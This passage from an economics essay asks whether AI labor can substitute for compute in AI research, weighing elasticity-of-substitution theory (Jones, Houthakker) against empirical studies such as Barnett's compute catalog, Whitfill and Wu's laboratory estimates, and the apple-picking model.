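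Recombination restores steady growth but not the Cobb-Douglas function. The growth model in *Recipes* has labor as its only input, so it has no elasticity of substitution between labor and capital. If each recipe had independent exponential values of a and b, the formula at the start of this section would apply with ln N growing steadily. Output would then grow steadily, but σ would stay at 0.5.

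The model also assumes that researchers can evaluate an enormous and rapidly growing number of recipes. Jones replies that only truly good ideas take time to evaluate, and that people can discard most combinations at a glance, as chess grandmasters do with most lines of play. How well this works in AI research depends on how many bad ideas researchers can reject without running experiments.

### What the data on ideas measure

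The direct evidence that Jones cites in the 2004 working paper comes mostly from patents, drugs and publications. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel found that a Pareto distribution accurately described the values of German and American patents above 500,000 dollars or 100,000 Deutsche Marks, but a lognormal fitted better over the whole range. Fernando Leiva Bertran used citations to value patents and found evidence of a Pareto distribution. Henry Grabowski's figures on the profits from new drugs show a highly skewed distribution. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that publications per scientist followed a Pareto distribution, and later work confirmed this in other fields, including economics.

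Jones sums up this literature as either supporting the Pareto distribution or finding it hard to tell from the lognormal. The difficulty matters because the two distributions differ most in the far tail, where data are scarce. In the earlier table, they give nearly the same productivity for the top one method in 1,000. For the top one in a million, the Pareto distribution gives a productivity 500,000 times the median, and the lognormal gives about 13,000 times. A laboratory with very abundant labor would rely on such rare methods, which need exceptionally little compute.

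The exponents of 0.5 to 1.5 that such studies typically find are also far below the 5 and 2.5 in Jones's simulation, and if the lower ones are right, labor can replace compute much further. But both sets of exponents could be right, because the studies measure the value of ideas, while the theorem concerns their output per unit of input. Suppose users flock to slightly better methods, so that a method with 10% more output per unit of compute is worth 61% more. Value then rises as the fifth power of productivity, so an exponent of 1 for value corresponds to an exponent of 5 for productivity. We could then infer little about β from the measured exponents without knowing how value and productivity are related.

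The value of ideas can have a heavy tail even when their productivity does not. If every new method saves exactly 5% of the compute it applies to, a method for a project with a budget of $1 million is worth $50,000, and one for a project with a budget of $1 billion is worth $50 million. If budgets follow a Pareto distribution, so do these values, even though every method is equally productive. Lotka's counts are even further from what the theorem needs, because they describe how many papers scientists publish, and a prolific scientist may never have had an exceptionally good idea.

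These data predate modern machine learning. Ranking machine-learning papers by citations would have the same problem, since citations also reflect how many people work on a topic. A direct test would need data on how much compute and how many hours of work each research method took to reach the same result. An economist could then estimate the tail of b and check whether methods that save compute also tend to save labor.

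## Does AI research meet the conditions of either theorem?

An economist would have to decide what counts as one research method before measuring how much compute and labor each method takes. Jones's theorem and Houthakker's suggest different definitions, and AI research partly fits both.

### Methods that last and projects that end

In Jones's model, a technique is a reusable way of doing research, such as testing ideas on small models and extrapolating the results to larger ones, stopping weak runs early, designing experiments more carefully, or ruling out ideas by theory alone. In Houthakker's model, a technique is more like a single project with a capacity limit. For example, a laboratory that rewrites a slow piece of its training code gets the speedup once, and putting more compute and labor into the same rewrite adds almost nothing.

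Research has both features because laboratories apply lasting methods to projects that end. Returns to scale are constant while good projects are plentiful, as in Jones's model. Once a laboratory has taken the best projects, returns to scale are decreasing, as in Houthakker's model.

Apart from a constant, Houthakker's function is Jones's function raised to the power (α+β)/(α+β+1). When α and β are both 1, the power is 2/3, so multiplying compute and labor by eight multiplies progress by four instead of eight. Whitfill and Wu allow for a similar penalty by raising research effort to a power of at most 1. But σ is 1 with or without the penalty, so a shortage of good projects lowers the return on extra researchers without making compute a bottleneck.

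Houthakker's firms can produce again next year, but a research project can be completed only once. If nothing refilled the pool of projects, Houthakker's function would give a laboratory's total progress from all the compute and labor it had ever used. With an exponent of 1/3 on each, a laboratory that used the same amounts of both every year would make 59% as much progress in its second year as in its first, and 49% in its third. This is one way for ideas to get harder to find. New discoveries partly refill the pool, since a new kind of model needs new training code, which somebody can then speed up.

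### How much compute different advances took

Both theorems assume many techniques whose ratios of labor to compute differ widely. Nobody has published the hours of work behind each research method, but Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a large body of text. All 36 were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, leading open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he added up the arithmetic operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted how fast the hardware was.

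| Operations used in the original paper | Innovations, cumulative |
|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 |
| Up to 10^19 | 11 |
| Up to 10^20 | 14 |
| Up to 10^21 | 18 |
| Up to 10^22 | 24 |
| Up to 10^23 | 29 |
| Up to 10^24 | 36 |

Even without the nine negligible cases, the most compute-intensive innovation took about 200,000 times as many operations as the least compute-intensive. Barnett calculates that limiting compute to the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the catalog.

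Eight of the nine negligible cases are ways to do the same arithmetic faster or to spread it over more chips. They don't change the trained model, so researchers can show that they work without training one. The projects did need a lot of hardware for a short time, in one case hardware about as fast as 480 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A laboratory that already owns a large cluster can set it aside for an hour, so these projects use almost no research compute there.

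The distribution in the table looks heavy-tailed. Among the 27 innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, each tenfold cut in the compute allowance leaves very roughly half as many. If every innovation counted as one unit of progress, β would be about 0.3, which is far below the 2.5 in Jones's simulation and would make compute easy to replace.

I would not use 0.3 in a forecast, because innovations differ greatly in value and the ones that took little compute are old. All five that took a measurable amount below 10^20 operations date from 2021 or earlier, while seven of the eight from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22. The catalog also leaves out failed experiments and work done in earlier papers. Barnett therefore calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used, although he adds that the researchers could probably have used less. Since the catalog has no data on labor,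 it can't show whether the innovations that took little compute took more thought.

### Moving compute and combining results

The theorems also assume that a producer can change the weights on its techniques. Laboratories seem able to do this quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models that write its code) had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a large shift from running experiments toward using compute for cognitive labor, although the statement doesn't give the starting share, which may have been tiny.

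It is less clear whether research results can add up or replace one another, as the theorems require. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped its components one at a time for older ones. They measured how much more compute the network needed after each swap to reach the same accuracy. Most single changes were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the gains from all the changes, including the move to Transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. The improvements partly do the same job, so multiplying their separate gains overstates the total.

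Parts of a system can also limit each other. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that are both necessary for training and whose compute costs add, so that overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If the two processes use equal resources at first, making one of them ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Making it infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Overall efficiency here is a CES function, with σ = 0.5, of the results of research rather than its inputs. If AI labor can improve only one of the two processes, neither theorem helps, because flexible research on one doesn't make up for a lack of progress on the other.

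Some parts also have little room to improve. A kernel, the low-level code that runs an operation on a chip, might already run at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so research could at most double its speed. This matters for many of the projects that need almost no compute, because they speed up existing arithmetic. The techniques that save the most research compute may therefore have some of the tightest capacity limits.

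### The strongest case for a common floor

The most serious argument that all research methods share a minimum compute need, or floor, is based on near-frontier experiments. A laboratory wants improvements that work in its largest models, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, and vice versa. If only a run close to the largest scale can show whether an idea works in those models, every discovery needs such a run, however researchers found the idea.

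Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run as

E = x · (research compute)/(training compute),

where x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If a laboratory can learn what it needs at one thousandth of full scale, x is 1,000. Better algorithms do not raise E, because they make research compute and training compute go further in the same proportion. Under this version of the argument, even a software breakthrough leaves the number of near-frontier experiments where it was.

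Estimates of how many such experiments a laboratory can run vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 90-to-10 split between research and final training compute at OpenAI in 2024, which would have allowed about 900 experiments, each using 1% of the compute of the final training runs. Whitfill and Wu, using a press report about the same company and year, put research compute at one third of training compute, which is enough for 33 experiments of that size.

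A floor of this kind would cap the benefit of extra labor, but the cap could be high. It equals the compute a laboratory now uses per advance divided by the compute one confirming run takes. Suppose an advance now takes 10 units of compute, of which 1 goes to the confirming run and 9 go to early exploration and failed candidates. Better ideas and experiments could eliminate much of the 9, so unlimited labor could speed up research by almost ten times. If successful confirming runs already take 8 of the 10 units, unlimited labor could speed up research by at most 25%. Cunningham and colleagues note that the composition of experimental compute is unclear, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to reality.

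Forethought reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. If they assumed that compute stayed the same, this implies that a laboratory of median employees uses at least six times as much compute per advance as the floor requires. These are only eight people's guesses, but they do not fit the view that laboratories are already close to the floor.

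The best empirical support for the floor argument comes from advances that look small in small models. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to between 20 and 29 million parameters, and compared the compute each needed to reach a given accuracy. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating their curves to compute levels typical of 2017 gives an advantage of 77 times, which keeps growing with more compute.

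*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave an influential estimate that the efficiency of pretraining rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, and for 3,360-fold when they extrapolate to 2023 compute. The 3,360-fold gain combines 352-fold from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, and only 2.6-fold from improvements that work equally well at every scale. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted statistical models to historical data and found that changes in how performance scales with model size and data contributed very little.

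*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a similar pattern in a direct test. It classified most influential advances as dependent on large amounts of compute. When tried on a small model, the compute-dependent advances either did nothing or slightly worsened performance. A laboratory that screened ideas only by whether they helped a small model would have rejected them.

Both studies show the scale at which an advance helps, though, not how much compute it took to discover. The Transformer brought the largest gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, yet by Barnett's count its inventors used 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight GPUs. Only three of the other 26 innovations whose compute could be measured took fewer operations.

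That was a lot of compute in 2017, however. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a notable model from 2023 took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations and that the compute used for such models grew 4.1-fold a year. By that trend, a notable model from 2017 took about 3 × 10^18, so the Transformer paper's experiments together used about 15 times as much. The example shows that researchers can discover a scale-dependent advance long before they can use it at the scale where it matters most, but it doesn't show that they can do so with experiments that are small for their time.

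### Could smaller experiments be enough?

Forethought's first reply to the near-frontier argument is that laboratories may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, x would then rise. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant x does not change their conclusions, so the reply works only if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating.

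Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated successfully, at least roughly. Using models with at most 29 million parameters, they estimated that the Transformer's advantage at 2017 compute levels was 77-fold. Earlier estimates were 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. A single small run would have shown only that the Transformer was better. Runs at several sizes also showed that its lead was growing, which a more patient researcher could have seen without a frontier-scale experiment.

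Extrapolation has also failed. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used fairly small models to work out how a laboratory should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data. Their rule was close to the best one within the range they tested, but at larger scales it put too little into data. In 2022 a second group found a better balance, in work known by the name of its model, Chinchilla. By Barnett's count, that work took about 10^23 operations, which is more than was used for 29 of the other 35 innovations in his catalog.

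Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models and partly to avoidable choices, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. The episode therefore supports both sides. Small runs misled the field at larger scales, but more careful work might have caught the avoidable part of the error without extra compute.

Barnett's trends give a broader test. If every advance needed a near-frontier experiment, the compute behind each advance should have grown about as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. It grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At those rates, the experiments behind an advance shrink about 30-fold relative to notable models over seven years, or about 4-fold if their compute grew at the top of the confidence interval.

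The weakness of this test is that Barnett counted only the compute used in the paper that introduced each innovation, and he warns that validating an innovation at scale may take much more. In the one clear example in his catalog, the original paper on fill-in-the-middle, a way to train models to complete text from both sides, used 6.6 × 10^22 operations, and DeepSeek's later validation used 8.6 × 10^22. One case can't show what is typical.

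A confirming run can also test several changes at once, as a final training run does when a laboratory adopts more than one new idea. The floor then applies to each batch of ideas rather than to each idea, and a laboratory with more labor could prepare bigger batches. But the results would be hard to interpret because improvements overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and a failed batch takes more runs to sort out. The amount of compute that labor can save this way depends on how reliably researchers can weed out bad ideas before the large run.

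Small experiments may also be more useful than past progress suggests. Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favored large scales. They illustrate the sceptic's worry with an extreme formula in which capabilities equal min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows. But they suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scales because compute kept growing, which gave researchers no reason to look for others. A laboratory with fixed compute might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, and Barnett expects a similar response to scarcity, but nobody has yet observed a leading laboratory with fixed compute.

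### Many routes and a decade of scarcity

Forethought also argues that the sceptic has to show that compute limits every route to better AI. Possible routes include smaller experiments, better experimental design, better scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it use tools and plan) and models that generate their own training data. If any one of them works well enough with little compute, research as a whole can continue by using that route. This is Jones's model, in which only the output of the best technique counts.

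Laboratories have found a route to progress outside pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason at length before they answer improved them as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But these models take much more compute to run. The argument also depends on the routes being alternatives. If a capable system needs both a better architecture and better scaffolding, the two behave like A₁ and A₂ in the equation above, and progress on scaffolding alone soon stops improving the system.

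Forethought also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. Figures in Cunningham and colleagues' survey are consistent with the fall in experiments. Global AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and training compute 4- to 5-fold. If both rates had held for a decade, the number of near-frontier experiments would have fallen by a factor between 7 and 60.

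The argument depends, though, on how many experiments the leading laboratories could run, and they may have gained a rising share of the world's chips. Whitfill and Wu had no data on this ratio over time and assumed it was constant. They warn that their estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

The claim that progress did not slow is also hard to check. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each piece of text. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice the baseline when measured against ordinary Transformers. Because the design never changes, the measured progress comes entirely from larger training runs. The rate of discovery could therefore have declined even if the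 measured rate of algorithmic progress stayed steady.

If discovery held steady while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, something made up for the lost experiments. One candidate is staff growth at frontier laboratories, which was two- to threefold a year. A strict floor on near-frontier experiments would be consistent with this only if laboratories started with more of them than they needed. So if discovery did hold steady, the historical record counts against the view that compute has been a tight bottleneck all along. It is much weaker evidence about whether a bottleneck would appear if labor grew a thousandfold.

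### The apple-picking model

The theorems aren't the only way to add up unequal research tasks. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. Humans can reach every apple, but AI agents reach only those below a certain height. The agents are cheaper and pick their part of the tree faster. If h is the share of apples within their reach, then

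apples remaining = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H),

where x_H and x_A are spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples.

As an invented example, suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as humans do, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per million dollars. After 5 million dollars, agents alone leave 40.4% of the apples unpicked and humans alone leave 61%. After 10 million, agents alone still leave 40%, while humans alone leave 37%. With 10 million dollars, a laboratory does best by spending the first 2.6 million on agents and the rest on humans, which leaves 21%.

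Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's ability by the point at which humans catch up, about 9.2 million dollars in the example. This differs from a count of researchers because a second agent mostly finds improvements that the first has already found. They think that agents in early 2026 could add something like a week to a month of professional work to an already well-optimized algorithm, but that running the agent twice would not double that amount.

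They rely partly on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human contribution, a new optimizer called Muon, cut training time by 21%, and others have since used it in much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems saved 1.2% and 0.9%, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other by combining two operations on the chip. In a separate project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small model over two days, using a single H100 and runs of about five minutes each. The agent kept around 20 changes, which together cut training time by about 11%.

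Muon supports the claim that small experiments can be enough. Its inventors developed it on a model that trains in minutes, and it still works in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Karpathy's agent shows how much testing a laboratory can do with little compute. By Barnett's figure of about 10^15 operations a second for an H100, the whole project used at most 2 × 10^20 operations, less than most of the 2023 and 2024 innovations in Barnett's catalog. The gains were real but modest, and Karpathy did not consider them novel research.

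A later test by METR, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, produced the plateau that the model predicts. Interviews with NanoGPT contributors suggested that a 1% speedup costs about 2,500 dollars in human labor. The agents' first speedups cost less, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it provides little evidence of how the plateau would vary between runs.

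The apple-picking model resembles Houthakker's. A laboratory picks each apple once, just as it completes each project once. In both models, it spends money where the next dollar yields the most, and returns fall as it uses up the best opportunities. The laboratory as a whole also responds more flexibly than any one task, because it can move money between tasks.

The models differ in what happens when one input becomes abundant. With human effort fixed, no number of agents can reach the remaining 1 − h, so progress hits a ceiling. Houthakker's industry has no such ceiling, because it always has firms that need even less capital. The difference comes from how each model treats the hardest tasks. Suppose agents could find every apple, but at rates that varied from one apple to the next and were often close to zero. If those rates followed a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 1/2, the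 share of apples left after spending x would be 1/√(1 + x), in suitable units. Agents would pick half of the apples by x = 3 and 90% by x = 99. The spread of difficulties would produce a power law instead of a ceiling, much as a spread of input needs does in Houthakker's model.

The theorems also oversimplify cognitive labor by measuring it with one number, L, so a thousand copies of a weak agent can equal a smaller number of better ones. In the apple-picking model, extra copies clear the lower branches faster, but only a better generation of agents can reach the higher ones.

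Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they leave out compute and treat progress as a result of thinking alone. They mention that pretraining may be hard for agents because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures. If they are right, projects that need little agent labor also tend to need little compute, while difficult projects tend to need a lot of both. Such positive dependence between labor productivity and compute productivity puts σ below 1 in Growiec's model, even when both tails are Pareto.

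## What do estimates of the elasticity in research show?

If AI research drew on many methods with independent Pareto tails, σ between compute and labor would be near 1 once laboratories had time to change methods. If methods that save labor also tended to save compute, σ would stay below 1 even then. Estimates over long periods can help distinguish these cases if researchers changed their methods and the ratio of compute to labor varied a lot during the period.

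### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu describe their study as the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research. It covers DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They assume that each laboratory gets its research effort as cheaply as it can and that AI systems did none of the cognitive labor before 2025. For a CES function, cost minimization implies

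ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln(γ/(1 − γ)),

where w is a researcher's pay, r is the price of research compute and γ is the weight on compute. The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of the line that relates compute per employee to the price of labor relative to compute, both in logarithms. Each firm gets its own constant, which removes permanent differences between firms.

The data involved a lot of guesswork. The headcounts include all staff, because the source does not separate researchers from operations staff. Pay comes from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price per operation of the chips each firm was probably using. Training compute is the yearly total for each firm's models in a public database, and research compute is always one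 third of that total.

A second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. These experiments get more expensive as the largest models grow, so the price of each is r multiplied by training compute. This adds the term (1 − σ) · ln(training compute) to the equation, so the regression controls for training compute. The table gives σ for both versions, with standard errors in brackets.

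| Data or method | Research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local pay levels as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

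Taken at face value, the first column mostly implies that a laboratory can easily replace compute with labor, and the second that it cannot at all. Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks support this contrast. But with a different calculation of compute prices, the first version gives 0.89, about one standard error below 1. The estimate for 2020 onward is less than one standard error above 1. Neither estimate rules out a Cobb-Douglas function.

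The standard errors are probably too small, because the method used to account for correlation between observations from the same firm is unreliable with only four firms. Whitfill and Wu also report Monte Carlo standard errors, which are 0.66 and 0.42 for the main estimates. These give a 95% interval for near-frontier experiments with an upper end of about 0.7.

A negative σ is impossible for a firm that minimizes its costs. It would mean that when experiments became cheaper relative to pay, the firm ran fewer of them per researcher to get the same result. But the firm could have used that same mix of inputs before experiments became cheaper, when saving on them was worth more, so it was wasting money either then or now. Since the estimate of −0.10 is well within one standard error of 0, Whitfill and Wu interpret it as an elasticity of about 0.

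### How the same data give both answers

Suppose that over several years a laboratory's staff grows 8-fold and its research compute and training compute each grow 512-fold, while pay stays the same and the price of an operation falls to one eighth.

| | Research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to pay | ÷ 8 | × 64 |
| Quantity per employee | × 64 | ÷ 8 |
| Spending per employee | × 8 | × 8 |
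| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

Spending on compute per employee rises 8-fold in both columns. If the laboratory buys operations, it spent more on them as they got cheaper, which makes compute a substitute for labor. If it buys near-frontier experiments, it spent more on them as they got more expensive, which makes experiments a complement. Whitfill and Wu explain the gap between their two results in the same way. The dispute is therefore about which unit of compute matters for research, which cannot be determined from price data.

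In this example σ is 0.5 for experiments, while the regression gives about 0. Part of the reason may be the assumption that research compute is always one third of training compute. Under that assumption, if a laboratory's headcount never changed, its research compute per employee would be exactly proportional to its training compute. A regression that controlled for training compute would then attribute all the variation to training compute and none to prices, so its estimate of σ would be 0 even if the true σ was 2.58.

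Holding training compute fixed also fixes research compute, so the regression can only explain changes in headcount. The −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, a firm had about 1% more staff, including salespeople and lawyers, when pay was 10% higher relative to the price of compute. The R² of 0.98 doesn't show that the model is good, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

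Whitfill and Wu argue that if the first model were correct, adding training compute as a control would not change σ, but it does. This argument would be strong if they had measured research compute separately. They did not, so the control can push the estimate toward 0 even if the first model is right. The near-frontier estimate is therefore weak evidence that experiments and labor are complements.

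### Prices, pay and productivity

The estimate of 2.58 has a different problem: it depends on the assumption that prices caused every rise in compute per employee. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to pay and compute per researcher rises fourfold. This could happen if σ is 2, or if σ is 0.5 and better software tools have made each hour of a researcher's work eight times as productive relative to compute. When σ is below 1, more productive researchers need more compute to keep them busy.

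Whitfill and Wu recognize that labor productivity could raise both pay and compute per employee. They try to address this by using local pay for skilled workers to predict the price of labor relative to compute, assuming that local pay does not otherwise affect how a global AI company does research. The results barely change. This method helps if AI laboratories bid up pay in response to their own productivity, but it helps less if local pay, compute per employee and researchers' productivity all happened to rise over the same decade.

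Better algorithms also lower the effective price of compute, but the first model leaves this out. If a new training method lets a laboratory run the same experiment with a third of the operations, the experiment is cheaper even if chip prices stay the same. In an invented example, compute gets 30% cheaper each year relative to pay, and compute per employee rises at the rate that gives a σ of 2.58. If algorithms also triple the useful work per operation every year, σ falls to about 1.4. The correction adds the same amount to the growth of effective compute per employee and to the rate at which its price falls relative to pay, so it moves any estimate toward 1 but never past it. It makes no difference to the near-frontier version, where the gain in efficiency cancels out.

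Prices are uncertain for other reasons. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40% of total pay, and a constant error in that share would not affect the estimate. But employees at AI companies receive much of their pay in equity, whose value has changed enormously. The main cost of growing quickly may also be training and managing new staff rather than paying them. Some laboratories get compute through investments by cloud companies or at bulk discounts, so they may not pay the rental price. Controlling for the previous year's headcount could correct for part of the cost of growing, but the other errors would remain.

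Undercounting compute is less serious if the undercount is always by the same factor, because the regression's constant absorbs it. An undercount that grows over time would bias σ, because relative prices also have a trend, and it is hard to separate the two trends with only 27 observations.

The study's period and level do suit the theorems, because Jones's result is about a single producer and a laboratory that existed from 2014 to 2024 changed most of its methods. But σ may also have changed over that time. The estimate for 2020 onward is lower than the one for the whole period, though the errors are large enough that the difference could be chance. If σ falls as the mix of inputs changes, a speedup from AI labor could be large at first and then fade.

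The data also don't distinguish between kinds of labor. No laboratory could hire researchers who thought a hundred times as fast as its existing staff, so the data don't show whether faster or more skilled thinking replaces compute better than more researchers do.

### What laboratories spend on compute

Spending shares can be used to test whether σ is below 1 with less data. If it is, a fall in the price of compute relative to pay should reduce compute's share of research spending, because laboratories buy more compute but not enough to make up for the lower price. For example, if a laboratory spends half its research budget on compute and the relative price falls to a tenth of its old level, compute's share should fall below half.

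| σ | Share of spending on compute afterward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 39% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 76% |
| 2.58 | 97% |

Compute became much cheaper relative to pay during the period that Whitfill and Wu studied, and the share of spending that went to pay fell. So a CES function with σ below 1 does not fit if we measure compute in operations and assume that nothing else changed.

A sceptic can reject either assumption. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive, so a rising share of spending on them fits a σ below 1. Rising researcher productivity would have the same effect, as in the example above. Laboratories may also have bought compute for purposes other than that year's research, such as serving customers or preparing for automated research later.

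Under the near-frontier explanation, a laboratory that doubles its staff, research compute and training compute can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Oddly, if σ is 0 and experiments are the scarce input, the extra staff and compute add nothing to its research effort. The laboratory could instead run twice as many experiments by keeping its largest training run at the old size. Past data provide little evidence about that option because leading laboratories kept making their largest runs bigger.

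If σ is 1, spending shares also give an estimate of θ. Cunningham and colleagues show that for a firm that minimizes costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the rest and the same split applied to research, θ would be about 2/3, and eight times the labor would double output with the same compute.

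This assumes that laboratories spend their money where it increases progress most. Suppose a manager believes that doubling the number of researchers would raise progress by 50%, and doubling compute would raise it by 20%. A cost-minimizing laboratory with a Cobb-Douglas production function would then spend 2.2 times as much on researchers as on compute. If it actually spends more on compute, either the manager is wrong or hiring is limited by something other than pay. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending shares reveal what a firm believes about its inputs even when it does not minimize costs.

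### Fifty years of American research

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) provides the most direct test of whether research as a whole is Cobb-Douglas. It covers research and development (R&D) in the United States from 1968 to 2019 and measures output by the number of patent applications. R&D capital includes laboratory equipment, computers and buildings. The paper calculates it by adding up past investment and subtracting 15% a year for depreciation. The data on R&D labor come from a monthly survey of workers and cover scientists, engineers, technicians, health professionals and computing staff.

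They estimate a CES function together with an equation for how spending divides between capital and labor. Unlike Whitfill and Wu, they let the productivity of each input change over time. Price and quantity data alone cannot separate substitution from technical change that favors one input, so an economist has to assume some pattern for productivity, and the estimate of σ depends on that pattern.

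| How productivity changes | σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth for capital and labor | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Accelerating or slowing growth for both | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Constant growth for labor, a long wave for capital | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| The same, with capital's weight also estimated | 0.76 | 0.06 |

Growiec and colleagues prefer the last two versions because they fit the data far better. In both, σ is significantly below 1, so they conclude that R&D capital and labor are complements. In the other two versions, σ is not significantly different from 1 at the 5% level.

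They repeat the exercise with other measures of ideas. With growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more capital and labor do not explain, σ is about 0.6 in the best-fitting versions. With the number of highly cited patents up to 2009, it is between 0.5 and 0.8. They also dispute the view that ideas are getting harder to find. In their main results, the overall productivity of research inputs fluctuates around a constant average, and the effective supply of R&D capital lags behind that of R&D labor. They conclude that researchers need better equipment to find new ideas, and that hiring more researchers isn't enough.

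The study covers a whole country over half a century, enough to include both new methods and shifts between existing ones. If the theorems' conditions held for research in general, σ should have been close to 1. An estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 is evidence against those conditions holding, though it still allows for a great deal of flexibility.

The evidence is weaker than the small standard errors suggest, because the estimates may miss substitution that happens through a change of methods. When researchers switch to methods that use more equipment, output per worker rises and output per unit of equipment falls. In a model that lets productivity drift, such a switch can appear as technical change instead of substitution, so the estimated σ may reflect only the smaller movements that remain. In the simulation by León-Ledesma and Satchi, a standard regression can give an estimate of 0.6 when the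 long-run elasticity is 1.

Estimates of σ depend heavily on how a method separates substitution from technical change. R&D capital per unit of R&D labor grew about 1.3% a year, and real pay in R&D grew 0.85% a year. If the rental price of capital had stayed constant, Whitfill and Wu's method, which attributes all the growth in capital per worker to relative prices, would give a σ of about 1.5. That method counts technical change as substitution, while the method of Growiec and colleagues can count substitution as technical change, so the true σ could be above or below 1.

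It is also unclear how well the result carries over to AI. Most R&D capital in the study is unrelated to AI experiments, and an industry's number of patents depends on how readily its firms file for them as well as on its ideas. An AI lab can also move compute between projects much faster than a university can replace a telescope.

### Figures borrowed from factories

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, the debate relied on estimates for the rest of the economy. The best known comes from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's study of capital and labor in American manufacturing, and writers on AI often put it at 0.7. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labor markets in developing countries, gives the range in Oberfield and Raval's 2021 paper as 0.5 to 0.7 and notes that it applies to traditional capital, not AI.

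An estimate for a whole sector can include production that moves between factories with different methods, as in Houthakker's industry. The longer the factories had to respond, the more discovery of new methods it can include. Forethought argues that labor can probably replace compute in AI research more easily than one input replaces another in the fields economists have studied. This is plausible because software is easier to change than machinery, but it too is an argument from analogy.

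Forethought's objection about small changes in the input ratio matters more. Suppose compute is fixed, and compute and labor have equal weights. Doubling labor raises output by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if σ is 0.7, a difference that is hard to detect in real data. Multiplying labor by a thousand raises output 32-fold if σ is 1 but only 4.5-fold if σ is 0.7.

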